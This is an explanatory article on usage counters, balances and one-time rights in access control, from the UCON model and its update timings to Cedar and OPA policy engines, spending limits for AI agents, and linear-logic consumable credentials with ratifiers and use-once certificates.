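# Usage counters, balances and one-time rights: when access rules update them, and how they limit AI agents

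## What are mutable attributes and consumable rights?

A mutable attribute is a stored value about a user, agent or resource that a system changes as a side effect of use. Examples are the credit on a prepaid phone card and the number of copies a customer may still make of a purchased album. A consumable right is a permission that its holder uses up by exercising it, once or a fixed number of times. Both ideas come from access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Operators of AI agents (programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching, buying or sending email) use the same ideas when they limit how much an agent may spend or how often it may act.

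In an ordinary access decision, a subject asks to do something to an object, as when an accountant asks to open a payroll file. The system applies a rule to facts about the two, called attributes, such as the accountant's role, the file's classification and the department that owns the file. If the attributes satisfy the rule, the system allows the request. Access doesn't change these attributes, so the same request tomorrow gets the same answer. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes this as the traditional view, in which a right allows repeated access until somebody revokes it.

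To enforce a rule such as "each customer may print this book twice", the system needs a count that changes with every print. It allows the first two prints and refuses the third, even though the third is otherwise identical. The system must therefore update the count as well as decide whether to allow each print. An error in the update makes later decisions unreliable but doesn't affect the print in progress.

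### Usage control

Park and Sandhu proposed a general model for such rules, called usage control, or UCON. It combines traditional access control with digital rights management, which publishers use to restrict the copying of music and books. A decision in UCON can depend on authorizations (tests on the attributes of subject and object), obligations (things the subject must do, such as accepting a licence) and conditions (facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day). The model adds two properties that older ones mostly lacked. Continuity means that the system can keep checking during a use and can stop it midway. Mutability means that the use itself can change the attributes, and Park and Sandhu give "$10 worth usage", five uses a day and printing twice as examples. They trace the idea of a right as a permission for one use, or for a fixed number *k* of uses, to earlier work by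 Thomas and Sandhu on task-based authorization. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends UCON's continuous checks to the question of how much freedom an agent should have at a given moment.

### Kinds of mutable attribute

Park, Zhang and Sandhu (2004), in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, sorted attributes first by who changes them. An administrator-controlled attribute changes only when a person decides to change it. That person is usually a security officer, but can be an ordinary user, such as a parent who sets a child's limit at an online music store to $20 a month. A system-controlled attribute changes automatically with use. Park and colleagues call administrator-controlled attributes "immutable", but this means only that the system never changes them on its own. The parent can still raise the $20 limit at any time. A spending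 rule typically needs one attribute of each kind. In this example, the rule compares the immutable $20 limit with the mutable amount the child has spent so far this month.

Attributes also differ in how long they live. A temporary attribute exists for a single use, while a persistent one survives to inform later decisions. A call on a prepaid phone card involves both. When the call starts, the system divides the card's credit by the price per minute to find how long the caller may talk, and then counts the minutes. With $6 on the card and a price of 20 cents a minute, the caller may talk for 30 minutes. If the caller hangs up after ten, the system discards the allowed time and the minute count, both temporary, and reduces the card's persistent credit to $4. (The system can make such a change before, during or after the use, and the choice affects what the rule can guarantee.)

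Park and colleagues name five purposes for changing attributes: keeping tasks with different people or with the same person (exclusive and inclusive attributes), tracking an amount that falls or rises with use (consumable and creditable attributes), cutting off a use in progress (immediate revocation), recording that a user has done something the rule requires (obligation), and adjusting a user's permissions based on what that user has already accessed (dynamic confinement). Spending limits and quotas rely on consumable and creditable attributes.

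### Burning CDs and observing operations

The consumable example comes from an early policy of Apple's iTunes music service, which let a user burn the same list of songs to CD ten times. In the notation of Park and colleagues, lightly simplified:

```
allowed(s, o, burn)  ⇒  available(o) ≥ 1
preUpdate:  available(o) = available(o) − 1
```

Here *s* is the user, *o* is the list of songs, and *available(o)* is the number of burns left for that list. The arrow means "only if", so the user may burn the list only if at least one burn remains. Park and Sandhu chose this direction so that other rules can add requirements. The second line updates the count. The first burn lowers it from 10 to 9, the tenth lowers it from 1 to 0, and the eleventh attempt fails the test.

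The number in this example belongs to the list, not the user. Each list is a separate object with its own ten burns, so a customer with fifty lists has five hundred burns. A single count attached to the user would have capped burns across all the lists. Park and colleagues treat the choice between subject and object as a design decision. For some rules either gives the same result, but with a plain counter the choice determines whether the limit applies to each user or to each object. The same choice arises with AI agents, where a count may belong to one agent, one session, one customer or a whole team.

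Their creditable example is a hospital rule: a nurse must observe five operations before taking part in one.

```
allowed(s, o, observe)      ⇒  s is a nurse, o is an operation
preUpdate:  exp(s) = exp(s) + 1

allowed(s, o, participate)  ⇒  s is a nurse, o is an operation, exp(s) ≥ 5
```

The attribute *exp(s)* holds the number of operations the nurse has observed. A new nurse starts at 0 and may observe but not take part. The fifth observation raises the value to 5, which satisfies the second rule, so using the right to observe has given the nurse the right to take part. No update lowers *exp(s)*, so taking part doesn't use up this second right, and the nurse keeps it permanently.

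A missed update has opposite effects on the two kinds. If the system fails to record a burn, a customer limited to ten can make an eleventh. If it fails to record an observation, a nurse who must watch five operations before taking part has to watch a sixth, which is inconvenient but safe. Money limits are consumable, so a missed update allows more spending than intended.

### Where the number is kept

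To apply such a rule, a system needs an enforcement point and a ledger. The enforcement point is the component that every request passes through and that can refuse it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a current example, a gateway that intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the operator's policies before letting it through. The ledger stores the numbers where the agent cannot change them. This matters because, as Park and Sandhu noted early on, any rule based on attributes needs a trusted source for their values, and when the values are mutable, the changes must be trustworthy too.

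A limit is the total that a user or agent may consume in a period or a task. A hard limit refuses further use, whereas a soft limit only warns. The balance is what remains:

```
balance = limit − recorded use − reservations
```

A reservation is an amount the system sets aside before a use when it does not yet know the final cost. If the limit is $10, recorded use is $4 and the reservation is $2, the balance is $4.

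Many systems leave access decisions to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules and returns "allow" or "deny". Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, is typical. A Cedar request names a principal (the subject), an action, a resource (the object) and a context (any other relevant details). According to Cedar's documentation, the application must gather all the relevant information and supply it with the request. The engine evaluates only that request, so the same request gets the same answer whatever happened before, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

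Such an engine therefore cannot count. If a policy permits five emails, the sixth request to send one looks exactly like the first, so the engine must give it the same answer. The engine can enforce the limit only if each request includes the number of emails already sent. Something outside the engine has to store that number, increase it after each email and include it in the next request. Cedar's designers accepted this because it lets auditors reproduce a decision from the request and the policy, and lets automated tools prove things about a set of policies without considering every possible history.

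Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes another widely used engine that is not meant to be the source of truth for outside data. The engine holds at most a copy, and some other system keeps the original. The calling program can put the data in the request, a separate service can copy it into the engine, or the engine can fetch it while evaluating a rule. Rego, Open Policy Agent's rule language, can read data but cannot write it.

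Baldo, Ion and colleagues (2025), in *OWSM*, worked around this for an interface where each call uses one token from a monthly allowance. They put a wrapper around the engine and kept the count in a separate store. Their rule allows a call if the counter is above 0, and also computes the counter minus 1. The wrapper takes the new count from the engine's answer, writes it to the store and passes on only the decision. Policy authors can write the test and the subtraction in the same rule, although the engine still changes nothing.

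Not every limit needs stored state. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) compares two rules about transfers. The first refuses any transfer above 10 credits, and the engine can apply it from the request alone. The second refuses any transfer that would take the team's spending over the past 24 hours above the team's limit, so the engine also needs the team's recent spending, which is not in the request. An application can supply that figure as context, but the engine does not control it. If the figure is wrong, the engine can reach the wrong decision even when it applies the rule correctly.

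Agent software already works this way. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a handler, a piece of code that runs before each tool call and adds a field named *call_count* to the request. The sample policy permits an email while *call_count* is below 5. The handler does the counting, and the policy only compares the two numbers. The documentation is unclear about whether the count includes the email being decided on. It says that four emails are permitted and the fifth is refused, which is consistent with including it. But it also describes the field as a count of successful calls, in which case the count would be 4 at the fifth request and the policy would permit it. According to Strands Agents' *cedar_authorization* reference, the handler saves its counts in the agent's own state, so they survive a restart. The counts are therefore stored outside the policy engine, but they are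 not a ledger, because any code with write access to the agent's state could change them.

AWS has since moved the record-keeping into the service around the engine. As *Temporal policies* describes, the service records the events of each session, and a rule can count them or add up their amounts over a period. These rules use Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. A log of events takes more storage than a single counter, but the same log can be used to calculate several things, such as how many transfers an agent made in the past hour and their total amount. In AWS's system, a rule that counts an action includes the request being decided, which settles the doubt about the fifth email for that system. Cedar itself still stores no history. The Dogwood interpreter calculates the result from the log and fills in a context field before Cedar decides. The drawback, InfoQ reports, is that Cedar's automated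 reasoning tools do not work on such rules.

### An agent with $10

An operator might give an agent $10 for a research task in which each call to a search service costs $3. Park and Sandhu's rule for prepaid credit, which applies directly here, allows a use if the credit is at least the price, then subtracts the price from the credit.

The agent never handles the balance. When it sends a request, the enforcement point reads the balance from the ledger and passes it to the policy engine with the price. The engine compares the two and returns its decision. If the decision is "allow", the enforcement point has the ledger subtract $3 and forwards the call to the search service.

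| Call | Balance before | Test | Decision | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 10 ≥ 3 | allow | $7 |
| 2 | $7 | 7 ≥ 3 | allow | $4 |
| 3 | $4 | 4 ≥ 3 | allow | $1 |
| 4 | $1 | 1 ≥ 3 | refuse | $1 |

The limit stays at $10, and only the balance changes. The agent ends with $1, which is too little to pay for this service but could pay for a cheaper one.

Some real budgets use a looser test than comparing the balance with the price. *Concordat* (2026), a design for structured sessions between agents, includes a budget in tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure model use), tool calls and US dollars, and a run stops once any limited amount reaches zero. The software does not include model prices, so the application has to charge the dollar amounts itself. If stopping at zero were the only test, the agent with $1 left would get its fourth call and its spending would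 reach $12, a $2 overshoot (the amount by which actual use exceeds the limit). Comparing the balance with the price prevents the overshoot here only because the price is fixed beforehand and nothing else draws on the $10 between the comparison and the subtraction.

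## Should the balance be updated before, during or after the use?

The search service in the last example charges a fixed $3, so the system can subtract the price before it forwards the call. For many other uses, the price isn't known until the use ends. A phone call costs more the longer it lasts, and a call to a language model costs more the more text the model produces. For such uses, the system's designer has to choose when to update the balance, which affects how far spending can exceed the limit and who bears the loss if the use is interrupted.

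### How the usage control model numbers updates

Park and Sandhu keep the timing of the decision apart from the timing of the update. The system may decide once, before the use starts ("pre"), or it may go on deciding while the use runs ("ongoing"), in which case it can stop the use midway. Updates have numbers:

- 0: no update
- 1: a pre-update, before the use starts
- 2: an ongoing update, while the use runs
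- 3: a post-update, after the use ends

A label such as preA1 shows when the system makes the decision and when it makes the update. "Pre" means the decision comes before the use, A stands for authorization, and 1 means the update also comes before the use. The iTunes rule is preA1 because the system tests the number of burns left and lowers it before the burn begins. A rule that lets accountants open payroll files is preA0, where 0 means no update, because opening a file changes nothing.

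In the purely ongoing models, the system admits every request without a test and stops the use later if a test fails. Park and Sandhu expect most real systems to add a check at the start. For instance, if a system keeps checking whether a user's certificate has been revoked, it makes sense to check it at the start too.

They mark the combinations that they expect to be useful:

| Basis of the decision | Time of the decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
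|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizations or obligations | before the use | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Authorizations or obligations | during the use | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditions | before the use | yes | no | no | no |
| Conditions | during the use | yes | no | no | no |

Authorizations and obligations each contribute seven models and conditions contribute two, for a total of 16. Conditions have only the "0" column because, by definition, checking them changes no attribute of the user or the object.

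The top row has a "no" because a system that decides only at the start doesn't read the attribute again until the next request, so a change during the use cannot affect that use. In Park and Sandhu's example, Alice pays a digital library $1 for each hour of music. The library could add to her bill every minute, but this would not affect the track she is playing, and adding the charge once at the end gives the same bill with less work.

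Zhang, Park and colleagues (2004), in *A Logical Specification for Usage Control*, came to the same conclusion, assuming that no other use interferes. A year later, Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues (2005), in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, restored the missing case "for generality", because an update during one use can affect another use by the same person or of the same object. For example, if Alice starts a second track on another device, the decision to allow it could depend on a bill updated while the first is playing. The exclusion is therefore sound for a person who does one thing at a time, but not for a balance that several uses share. It also doesn't account for failures. A bill that the library updates every minute survives a crash better than one it writes only at the end.

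### Membership with metered payment

Park and Sandhu's example of a post-update is a library that charges its members by the minute. Lightly simplified, the rule is:

```
allowed(s, o, r)  ⇒  s is a member
postUpdate:  expense(s) = expense(s) + price(o, r) × minutes used
```

Suppose a member has run up $4.00 in expenses and the price is 2 cents a minute. The member asks to play a recording, the system confirms the membership, and the recording starts. When the member stops after 90 minutes, the system adds $1.80 to the expense, bringing it to $5.80. At the next request, the system again checks only for membership.

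This rule has a mutable attribute but no limit, because *expense(s)* never appears in the test. The decision is the same whether the member owes $5 or $5,000. Park and Sandhu leave collecting the money to a larger workflow outside the core model, in which the member pays the total periodically. The library is in effect giving credit, so it has to know whom to bill. By contrast, Park and Sandhu point out that a system can accept prepaid credit without knowing who the user is.

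The library could turn the rule into a spending limit by adding a second test, *expense(s) < B*, where *B* is the limit. The system would then refuse a new recording once *expense(s)* reached *B*. It still could not stop a recording in progress, because it checks the rule only at the start.

A designer can choose a post-update even when the price is known before the use. In a variant by Zhang and colleagues, members of a reading group may read any book in the group, and each book has a fixed reading cost. The system could just as well add this cost to the reader's expense when the reader opens the book, but it does so only when the reader finishes.

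### The prepaid phonecard

Park and colleagues use all three timings in their rule for the prepaid phone card described earlier. With the lines in the order in which the system applies them, the rule is:

```
allowed(s, o, connect)  ⇒  cardBal(s) ≥ price(o)
preUpdate:   allowedT(s) = cardBal(s) / price(o)
onUpdate:    usageT(s) = usageT(s) + 1
stopped(s, o, connect)  ⇐  usageT(s) > allowedT(s)
postUpdate:  cardBal(s) = cardBal(s) − usageT(s) × price(o)
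```

The reversed arrow in the fourth line means "if": the system stops the call if the minute count exceeds the allowed time. With a balance of 10 and a price of 1 a minute, the card can pay for ten minutes. A caller who keeps talking produces this run:

| Moment | Minute count | Is the count above 10? | Card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call starts | 0 | no | 10 |
| After 9 minutes | 9 | no | 10 |
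| After 10 minutes | 10 | no | 10 |
| After 11 minutes | 11 | yes, the system stops the call | 10 |
| Post-update | 11 | | −1 |

The printed rule therefore lets the balance fall below zero. After ten minutes the caller has used up the card, but the call continues for another minute because 10 is not greater than 10. The post-update then subtracts 11 from 10, which leaves −1, although Park and colleagues declare the balance to be a natural number. The fault affects only callers who talk until the system cuts them off. Anyone who hangs up within ten minutes is charged correctly.

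Replacing ">" with "≥" fixes the rule if the system counts each minute when it ends. The system then stops the call at 10 minutes, and the card's balance ends at 0. If the system counts each minute when it begins, "≥" cuts the caller off at the start of the tenth minute, after charging for it, so the system should run the test before it begins a new minute.

Rounding also affects the final balance. With a balance of 10 and a price of 3 per minute, the division gives 3.33, which the system rounds down to 3 because the allowed time must be a whole number. The printed rule stops the call at a count of 4 and leaves the card at −2, while the repaired rule stops it at 3 and leaves 1. Without rounding, even the repaired rule would stop the call at 4 and leave −2. In every case the deficit is at most the price of one minute.

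The card balance stays at 10 throughout the call, and only the temporary minute count moves. If the system crashes in the seventh minute and loses the count, the card still holds 10 and the caller has talked for nothing. (A second call on the same card at the same time would also start with ten minutes, a problem of shared balances that comes up later.)

Alternatively, the system can charge the card itself during the call, which Park and colleagues also permit. Park and Sandhu state that prepaid credit for timed use needs periodic updates during the use to prevent overuse. In the lecture slides *Usage Control (UCON) or ABAC on Steroids*, Sandhu (2016) classes the prepaid phonecard as an ongoing decision with an ongoing update. In this design, the system subtracts 1 from the card after each minute and ends the call when the card cannot pay for another. A crash in the seventh minute leaves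 4 on the card, and the phone company loses only the unfinished minute.

### The limit of 100 connections

Some limits apply to places that users occupy and give back, instead of to money that they spend. Park and colleagues describe a service that holds at most 100 internet connections and makes room for new ones by ending the connection that has been idle longest. In simplified form:

```
allowed(s, o, r)  ⇒  true
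preUpdate:   usageNum(o) = usageNum(o) + 1
onUpdate:    lastActiveT(s) = time of the latest activity
stopped(s, o, r)  ⇐  usageNum(o) > 100, and lastActiveT(s) is the earliest
postUpdate:  usageNum(o) = usageNum(o) − 1
```

Suppose 100 users have connections and another user asks for one. The system admits the request without a test and raises the count to 101. Because this is above 100, the system ends the connection that has been idle longest. The post-update then lowers the count to 100.

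For a moment, the service has 101 connections. This matters if there are only 100 lines or 100 paid licences, but hardly matters if the operator chose 100 to keep the service fast. Zhang and colleagues wrote two versions of a similar rule, with a maximum of ten users, that describe the same policy in ordinary words. In the 2004 version, a new request ends an old connection before the new user gets in. In the 2005 version, the system acts only once there are more than ten users, so the number reaches 11.

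The updates a system needs also depend on how it picks which connection to end. Park and Sandhu give three versions of the ten-user rule. If the system ends the connection that started earliest, it only needs to record each start time before the use. If it ends the one that has been idle longest, it must record activity throughout the use. If it ends the connection of the user with the most total time since the start of the fiscal year, it must add each session's time to the user's total after the session ends.

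In the version based on total time, as Zhang and colleagues note, the total leaves out the session in progress. A post-update records a use only after it ends, which can produce odd results. If a newcomer has been connected for 12 hours and another user has just connected but spent two hours online last week, the system ends the other user's connection, because the newcomer's recorded total is still zero.

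If a connection drops and the system never makes the post-update that lowers the count, the count stays one too high and the service can hold only 99 connections. After many such failures, hardly anyone could connect. A lost post-update on a phonecard has the opposite effect, because it lets the caller make calls for free.

### The order of events in one use

Park and Sandhu described the order of tests and updates only informally. Zhang and colleagues specified it precisely in an extended form of Leslie Lamport's temporal logic of actions, which describes a system as a sequence of states. Each state gives every variable a value, and an action is a step from one state to the next. Besides the attributes of the user and the object, Zhang and colleagues give each use a status, which can be initial, requesting, denied, accessing, revoked or end.

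| Step | What happens | Who acts | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | user | requesting |
| 2 | Check, with a refusal if it fails | system | requesting or denied |
| 3 | Pre-update | system | requesting |
| 4 | Permission | system | accessing |
| 5 | Repeated checks and ongoing updates, with a stop if a check fails | system | accessing or revoked |
| 6 | End, unless the system has already stopped the use | user | end |
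| 7 | Post-update | system | end or revoked |

A policy can leave out steps it doesn't need. The metered library skips steps 3 and 5, and the phonecard uses all seven.

The check comes before the pre-update, and its test need not hold afterwards. Suppose a customer with $10 of credit orders a $10 film. The test "credit is at least the price" succeeds, and the pre-update lowers the credit to $0. If the system repeated the test just before giving permission, it would refuse a customer who had already paid. Zhang and colleagues considered two stricter readings, in which the test must hold either at the moment of permission or all the way from request to permission. They rejected both because a pre-update can make the test false.

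The logic requires only that the post-update happen "eventually" after the use ends, which by itself would allow a delay of any length. Zhang and colleagues limit the delay by assuming that the formulas for one use cover only the time before the same user's next request for the same object. Within the model, a library member's bill is therefore up to date before the member asks for that recording again. But the bill may still be out of date when the member asks for a different recording that adds to it. Similarly, if an agent pays for a search service and a translation service from one balance, it may request a translation before the balance reflects its last search.

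A policy has separate post-update rules for uses that end normally and uses that the system stops. It can therefore treat them differently, for instance by adding an ended use to the user's total time and recording when and why a use was stopped. But a policy can also omit a necessary update from one of the rules. If the phonecard policy included the charge only in the rule for ended calls, a caller who talked until the system cut the line would pay nothing.

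None of the six statuses describes a use that breaks off by itself. Zhang and colleagues assume that every update takes effect instantly, and leave delays and failures to logging and recovery. Park and Sandhu leave similar details to the implementation. They note that a real system may make its "pre-update" before the use, as when it takes a lock that keeps others out, or just after the start, as when it deducts electronic cash. If the system crashes after the use starts but before it deducts the cash, the user gets that use without paying.

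### How far one user can overshoot

How far spending can overshoot the balance depends on when the balance is updated. The bounds below hold for one user who makes one call at a time, with each update applied before the next request. The example is again an agent with $10, but each call now costs up to $2, and the exact cost is known only when the call ends.

A **post-update** system records the cost of each call after it finishes and allows the next call while recorded spending *S* is below the limit *B*. Let *c_max* be the most one call can cost.

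```
before the last call:   S < B
cost of the last call:  c ≤ c_max
after the last call:    S + c < B + c_max
```

Once spending reaches *B*, the system refuses every further call, so only one call can take spending above *B*. The agent's total therefore stays below $12. In whole cents, the worst case is a $2 call that starts at $9.99 and brings spending to $11.99. Six calls at $1.90 would bring it to $11.40, and five calls at $2 to exactly $10.

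The bound on the excess is the same however many calls are made, but it matters more when a call is large relative to the limit. A possible excess of $2 is 20 per cent of a $10 limit and 0.2 per cent of a $1,000 limit. If nothing caps the cost of a single call, the excess has no bound.

The operator can prevent the overshoot by allowing a new call only while spending is at most *B − c_max*, here $8. The total then cannot exceed $10, but the agent may have to stop at $8.01 with $1.99 unspent.

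**Ongoing update.** The system reads the meter at intervals of length *Δ* and stops the call once spending has reached *B*. Let *ρ* be the highest rate at which the call can spend. At the last reading before the stop, spending was still below *B*, and it can have grown by at most *ρΔ* since then:

```
S at the stop  <  B + ρΔ
```

Suppose the service charges 5 cents a second, so a $2 call lasts 40 seconds. If the system takes a reading every ten seconds, the overshoot is at most 50 cents. A call that starts when the total is $9.99 has brought it to $10.49 by the first reading, and the system stops the call there. Taking a reading every second reduces the maximum overshoot to 5 cents, but the system then has to update the ledger 40 times during a full call instead of four.

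Under the printed phonecard rule, the overshoot reaches *ρΔ* exactly. The rate is 1 a minute and the interval is one minute. The overshoot is 1 because the rule stops the call only after use has exceeded the allowance, not when use reaches it.

Metering helps only if the cost builds up gradually and the system can stop the use at once. If a service charges the whole $2 in the first second, the agent can overspend by almost $2 however often the system reads the meter. Late reports also increase the possible overspend, as a later section discusses. If the system stops a call partway, the agent may have paid for an incomplete answer it can't use.

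**Pre-update.** The system subtracts an upper bound *u* before each call, and refuses the call if the balance is smaller than *u*. As long as no call costs more than *u*:

```
actual spending  ≤  sum of the amounts subtracted  ≤  B
```

With *u* at $2, the agent gets five calls and cannot spend more than $10. But if each call costs only 50 cents, the five calls cost $2.50 and the other $7.50 is left unused. When the price is fixed, as with a pay-per-view film, *u* equals the price and this waste does not occur.

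Returning the difference after each call, as the later section on unknown costs describes, recovers most of the money. At 50 cents a call, the agent then makes 17 calls for $8.50 and stops with $1.50 left, because the system would have to subtract $2 before another call. The guarantee holds only if no call costs more than the upper bound. If the system subtracts $2 and the call costs $3, the pre-update does not cover the extra dollar.

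A pre-update with refunds allows a call when the balance is at least $2, which for this agent means it has spent at most $8. The post-update with the early stop applies the same test. For one user who waits for every call to finish, the two designs make identical decisions unless a call fails.

### When the use fails midway

Suppose a call breaks off after 16 seconds, when it has cost 80 cents. With a pre-update, the system has already taken $2, so the balance is $1.20 too low until somebody corrects it. If the call fails before the service does any work, the balance is $2 too low. The operator's limit still holds, but the agent's user bears the loss. If the right can be used only once, the user loses it entirely.

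With an ongoing update every ten seconds, the ledger shows the 50 cents spent by the last reading but not the 30 cents spent since. A single failure can leave at most *ρΔ* of spending unrecorded.

With a post-update, the ledger does not record the cost of the failed call. If the agent keeps retrying, five failures at 80 cents each cost $4 and leave the balance unchanged. The bound of *B + c_max* holds only if every call ends with a recorded cost. Otherwise, there is no limit to what an agent can spend on failing calls. A system can fix this by treating a broken call as one that it stopped itself and charging whatever cost it can establish.

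Real services often need more than one timing. Sandhu's slides describe an internet provider that allows its free members 50 connections (pre-update) or 100 hours of use a month (post-update), and requires them to click an advertisement periodically while they are connected (ongoing update). If the provider checks the hours only when a connection starts, a member with 99 hours can start another session and exceed 100 by an amount that depends on how long the session can last. This provider also bars free members in the evening and applies that rule throughout the connection, so every session must end by the start of the evening, which limits the excess hours.

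| Timing | Suitable uses | Overshoot for one sequential user | Cost of a failure midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-update of a fixed price | Films, CD burns, one-time rights | None | The user has paid for a use that did not finish |
| Pre-update of an upper bound | Calls with an unknown cost but a known ceiling | None, but some money stays unused | The balance is too low by the unused part until a refund |
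| Ongoing update | Phone calls and other long uses that the system can meter and stop | At most *ρΔ* | Up to *ρΔ* goes unrecorded, at the provider's or operator's expense |
| Post-update | Uses whose cost appears only at the end, by known users whom the provider can bill | Less than *c_max* | The whole cost so far goes unrecorded, and again at every retry |
| Pre-update to take a place, post-update to return it | Connections and other places that users occupy for a time | One place, if the system admits the newcomer first | The place stays occupied until somebody corrects the count |

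## How can a right be made to work only once, or a fixed number of times?

The simplest one-time right is a counter that starts at 1. The iTunes rule described earlier uses the same kind of counter, starting at 10. A counter works well when one organisation both grants the right and controls the resource. It is less convenient when somebody else grants the right. If Alice wants to let Bob into her office once, somebody has to create a counter for that permission on the door's computer.

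The alternative is a credential that runs out with use, like a concert ticket that an usher tears at the entrance. Alice signs a digital statement that Bob may open her door once, and Bob takes it to the door on his phone. But Bob can copy the file, and Alice's signature is valid on every copy.

### Why ordinary logic cannot use up a permission

Some access-control systems require the requester to submit a formal proof that the policy allows the request. The signed credentials are the premises of the proof. In ordinary logic, a premise is still true after somebody has used it, so it can support any number of conclusions. Bugliesi, Calzavara and colleagues, in *Resource-aware Authorization Policies for Statically Typed Cryptographic Protocols*, show the problem with a simple rule, in which *c* is a client, *s* a server and *r* a resource:

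```
Req(c, s, r)  ⇒  Grant(c, s, r)
```

Under this rule, a single request justifies an unlimited number of grants, which is unacceptable for bank transactions or for an election where each vote must count once.

Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats premises as resources. Its implication, written ⊸, uses up the premises on its left to produce the conclusion on its right. If the rule uses ⊸ instead of ⇒, each grant needs its own request.

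Some premises should remain available after they are used, such as the fact that Alice is in charge of her office. *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, by Garg, Bauer and colleagues, therefore uses two lists of premises. A proof may use the items in Γ (gamma) any number of times, but must use each item in Δ (delta) exactly once. A personal cheque for $10 belongs in Δ, because the payee can cash it only once.

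Alice's permission belongs in Δ too. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, work through this case, in which Alice is out of town and Bob, her graduate student, needs a book from her office. When Bob asks to enter, the door's computer sends a nonce, a number that it generates afresh for each request. It opens the door if Bob can prove that Alice authorizes opening for that nonce. With 17 as the nonce, the proof is, in simplified form:

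```
Δ:  D = (Bob says open(n)) ⊸ (Alice says open(n)), for any n
Γ:  Q = Bob says open(17)

1.  Bob says open(17)       from Q, which remains
2.  Alice says open(17)     from D and line 1; D is now gone
```

*D* is Alice's permission and *Q* is Bob's signed request. If Bob comes back an hour later and the door's computer sends the nonce 18, he can sign a new request, but he cannot reach line 2 because *D* is gone. In ordinary logic *D* would still be there, and the same two steps would open the door again.

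Linear logic can also express a counter. In a course registration system that Garg and colleagues describe, the registrar issues one credential for the number of seats left in a course and another for the number of credits a student may still take. Registration uses up both and produces new ones with smaller numbers. If a student with 12 credits left joins a course worth 4, a credential for 8 replaces the one for 12.

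The system must apply the whole rule or none of it. The student also needs a credential for a free time slot. If the system used up the seat and credit credentials first, and the slot turned out to be taken, it would never produce their replacements. Nobody else could then join the course, and the student could not register for anything.

### Who records that a credential is spent

The proof above removes *D* only within that proof. Bob could start a second proof with another copy of Alice's file, and a checker given only the second proof would accept it. So a record outside the proofs has to show that Bob has already used the permission.

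In the system of Bowers and colleagues, each consumable credential names a ratifier, an online server that keeps this record. Bob's visit goes as follows:

1. The door's computer sends Bob's phone the statement to prove, including the nonce.
2. The phone builds a proof from Alice's permission and Bob's request.
3. The phone sends the proof to the ratifier named in the permission.
4. The ratifier checks the proof, confirms that the permission has a use left, records the use and signs a confirmation.
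5. The phone sends everything to the door's computer, which checks the proof and the signatures and opens the door.

The confirmation covers the credential, the proof and the statement with its nonce, so Bob can't reuse it for a later request. A credential can also allow several uses, which the ratifier counts. The counter is on a server that the credential names, so the door can accept one-time permissions from many people without keeping their counts.

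Bowers and colleagues chose to consume a credential at ratification, after the phone has searched for a proof and before the door's computer checks it. Consuming credentials during the search would waste most of Bob's, because the phone tries many combinations that lead nowhere. If the door's computer consumed them during the check, the same proof would be valid one minute and invalid the next, and nobody could tell which by reading it.

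A proof may need several consumable credentials with different ratifiers. Someone buying a cinema ticket, for example, needs both money and a free seat. If one ratifier deducted the money and the other then found the cinema full, the buyer would have paid for nothing. To prevent this, the ratifiers run a contract-signing protocol, in which either every honest party gets all the signatures or nobody does. Each ratifier records a use only if the protocol succeeds. A trusted third party settles disputes by completing a promised signature or cancelling the exchange. Bowers and colleagues warn against giving that role to the requester, who could cheat to gain unlimited use of a credential.

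Something can still go wrong after ratification, as when rain cancels a baseball game and the ticket holder should get the money back. The credential is then restored outside the logic. To make such cases rarer, the resource's owner can issue a consumable promise that the resource is available, and the policy can require the proof to include that promise. If the owner can't keep the promise, ratification fails and the requester loses nothing. The ratified proof also gives the requester evidence to show an arbiter.

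Bowers and colleagues measured a prototype on 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 computers. Each ratifier took about 50 milliseconds to check a proof with five reusable and five consumable credentials, plus 45 milliseconds to verify the certificates. Contract signing took longer than both steps. With *n* ratifiers, it needs on the order of *n*³ messages in *n*² rounds, and each message carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Bowers and colleagues expected a typical request to need at most two consumable credentials, and the office door needs only one.

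### A file system with one central record

Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, in *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, considered this protocol too slow, and unnecessary for a file system that already has a central enforcement point. They put all use-once certificates in one database. After every other test has succeeded, the file system opens a transaction that locks out other requests and takes these steps:

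1. Check that nobody has revoked the certificates behind the request.
2. Check that the use-once certificates are in the database and unused.
3. Mark them as used.
4. Commit the transaction, and then grant access to the file.

The system marks all the certificates as used in one transaction, so it marks either all of them or none. It runs the other checks first, so a request that would fail anyway doesn't use up a certificate.

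Like any pre-update, this order protects the limit but can deprive the user of a use. If the system crashes before the commit, the database undoes the marking and the certificate stays unused. If it crashes after the commit but before it opens the file, the user loses the certificate without getting access, though an administrator can find the case in the logs and restore the certificate. With the opposite order, a crash could leave the certificate unused after the user had read the file.

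Morgenstern and colleagues measured how long the file system took to read one file's metadata, such as its length and owner:

| Certificates needed for access | Time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 ms |
| 1 reusable | about 3.1 ms |
| 1 use-once | 156 ms |
| 10 use-once | 157 ms |
| 100 use-once | 279 ms |

A single use-once certificate makes access 60 times slower, but each certificate causes this delay only once. Ten certificates take hardly longer than one, so almost all the extra time comes from having to write to the database, not from the number of certificates. A reusable certificate needs only a read, to check for revocation. The test machine had a spinning hard disk, so current storage would probably reduce the delay. Morgenstern and colleagues also found little overhead in longer jobs, such as compiling software, but those jobs used no use-once certificates.

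A holder can also exchange a one-time right for a reusable one. In one example, a customer of a film rental service exchanges a ticket for permission to read a film any number of times over the next 30 days. The exchange uses up the ticket, and the permission expires after the 30 days. The service can revoke either at any time.

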